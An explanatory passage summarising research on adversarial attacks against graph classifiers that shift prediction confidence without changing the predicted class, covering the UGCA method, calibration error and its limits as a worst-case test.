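Accuracy can also understate the harm. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that change a model's confidence without changing any predicted class. A bank might automatically block transactions that a model classifies as fraudulent with 99% confidence. If an attacker lowers the confidence to 60% by adding links to both honest and fraudulent accounts, the prediction is still "fraud", but an employee may have to review the case. An attack can also raise the model's confidence in a wrong prediction, so that nobody reviews it.

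Attacks that change a model's confidence but not its predictions would count as failures in every test in the benchmark. A suitable measure of their effect is expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that reports 90% confidence on every prediction and is right 90% of the time has an error of zero. If an attack lowers its confidence to 50% without changing its predictions, the error rises to 40 points.

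Lowering a model's confidence without changing its predicted class is difficult. An earlier method for images reduces the gap between the two most likely classes. On a graph, changing a single edge can make the second class the most likely one, which violates the attacker's requirement that the prediction stay the same. Even when the method meets that requirement, it can leave most of the probability on two classes, although a seven-class model's confidence could be lowered further by spreading the probability across all seven.

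Dang and colleagues therefore push the probabilities towards equality across all classes. Their attack, UGCA, ranks candidate edges by whether they would keep the predicted class, and tries to restore that class if it changes. It also keeps several partial solutions instead of committing to the best edge at each step. They report that it greatly increases calibration error while preserving accuracy.

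They also conclude that models with higher accuracy or more classes are more vulnerable. This is plausible because a model's confidence in its prediction can't fall below 50% with two classes, but can fall to about 14% with seven. If both models are 90% accurate, the largest possible gap between accuracy and confidence is 40 points with two classes and 76 with seven.

UGCA is a worst-case test, since the attacker has full access to the model and can change edges freely. Some of the lost confidence may also not be damage, because a model that becomes less certain after gaining suspicious links might be responding correctly to the evidence it has. In the artificial graph example for K = 1, two false links lowered the best classifier's confidence from 97% to 62% without changing its answer, almost the same drop as in the fraud example.
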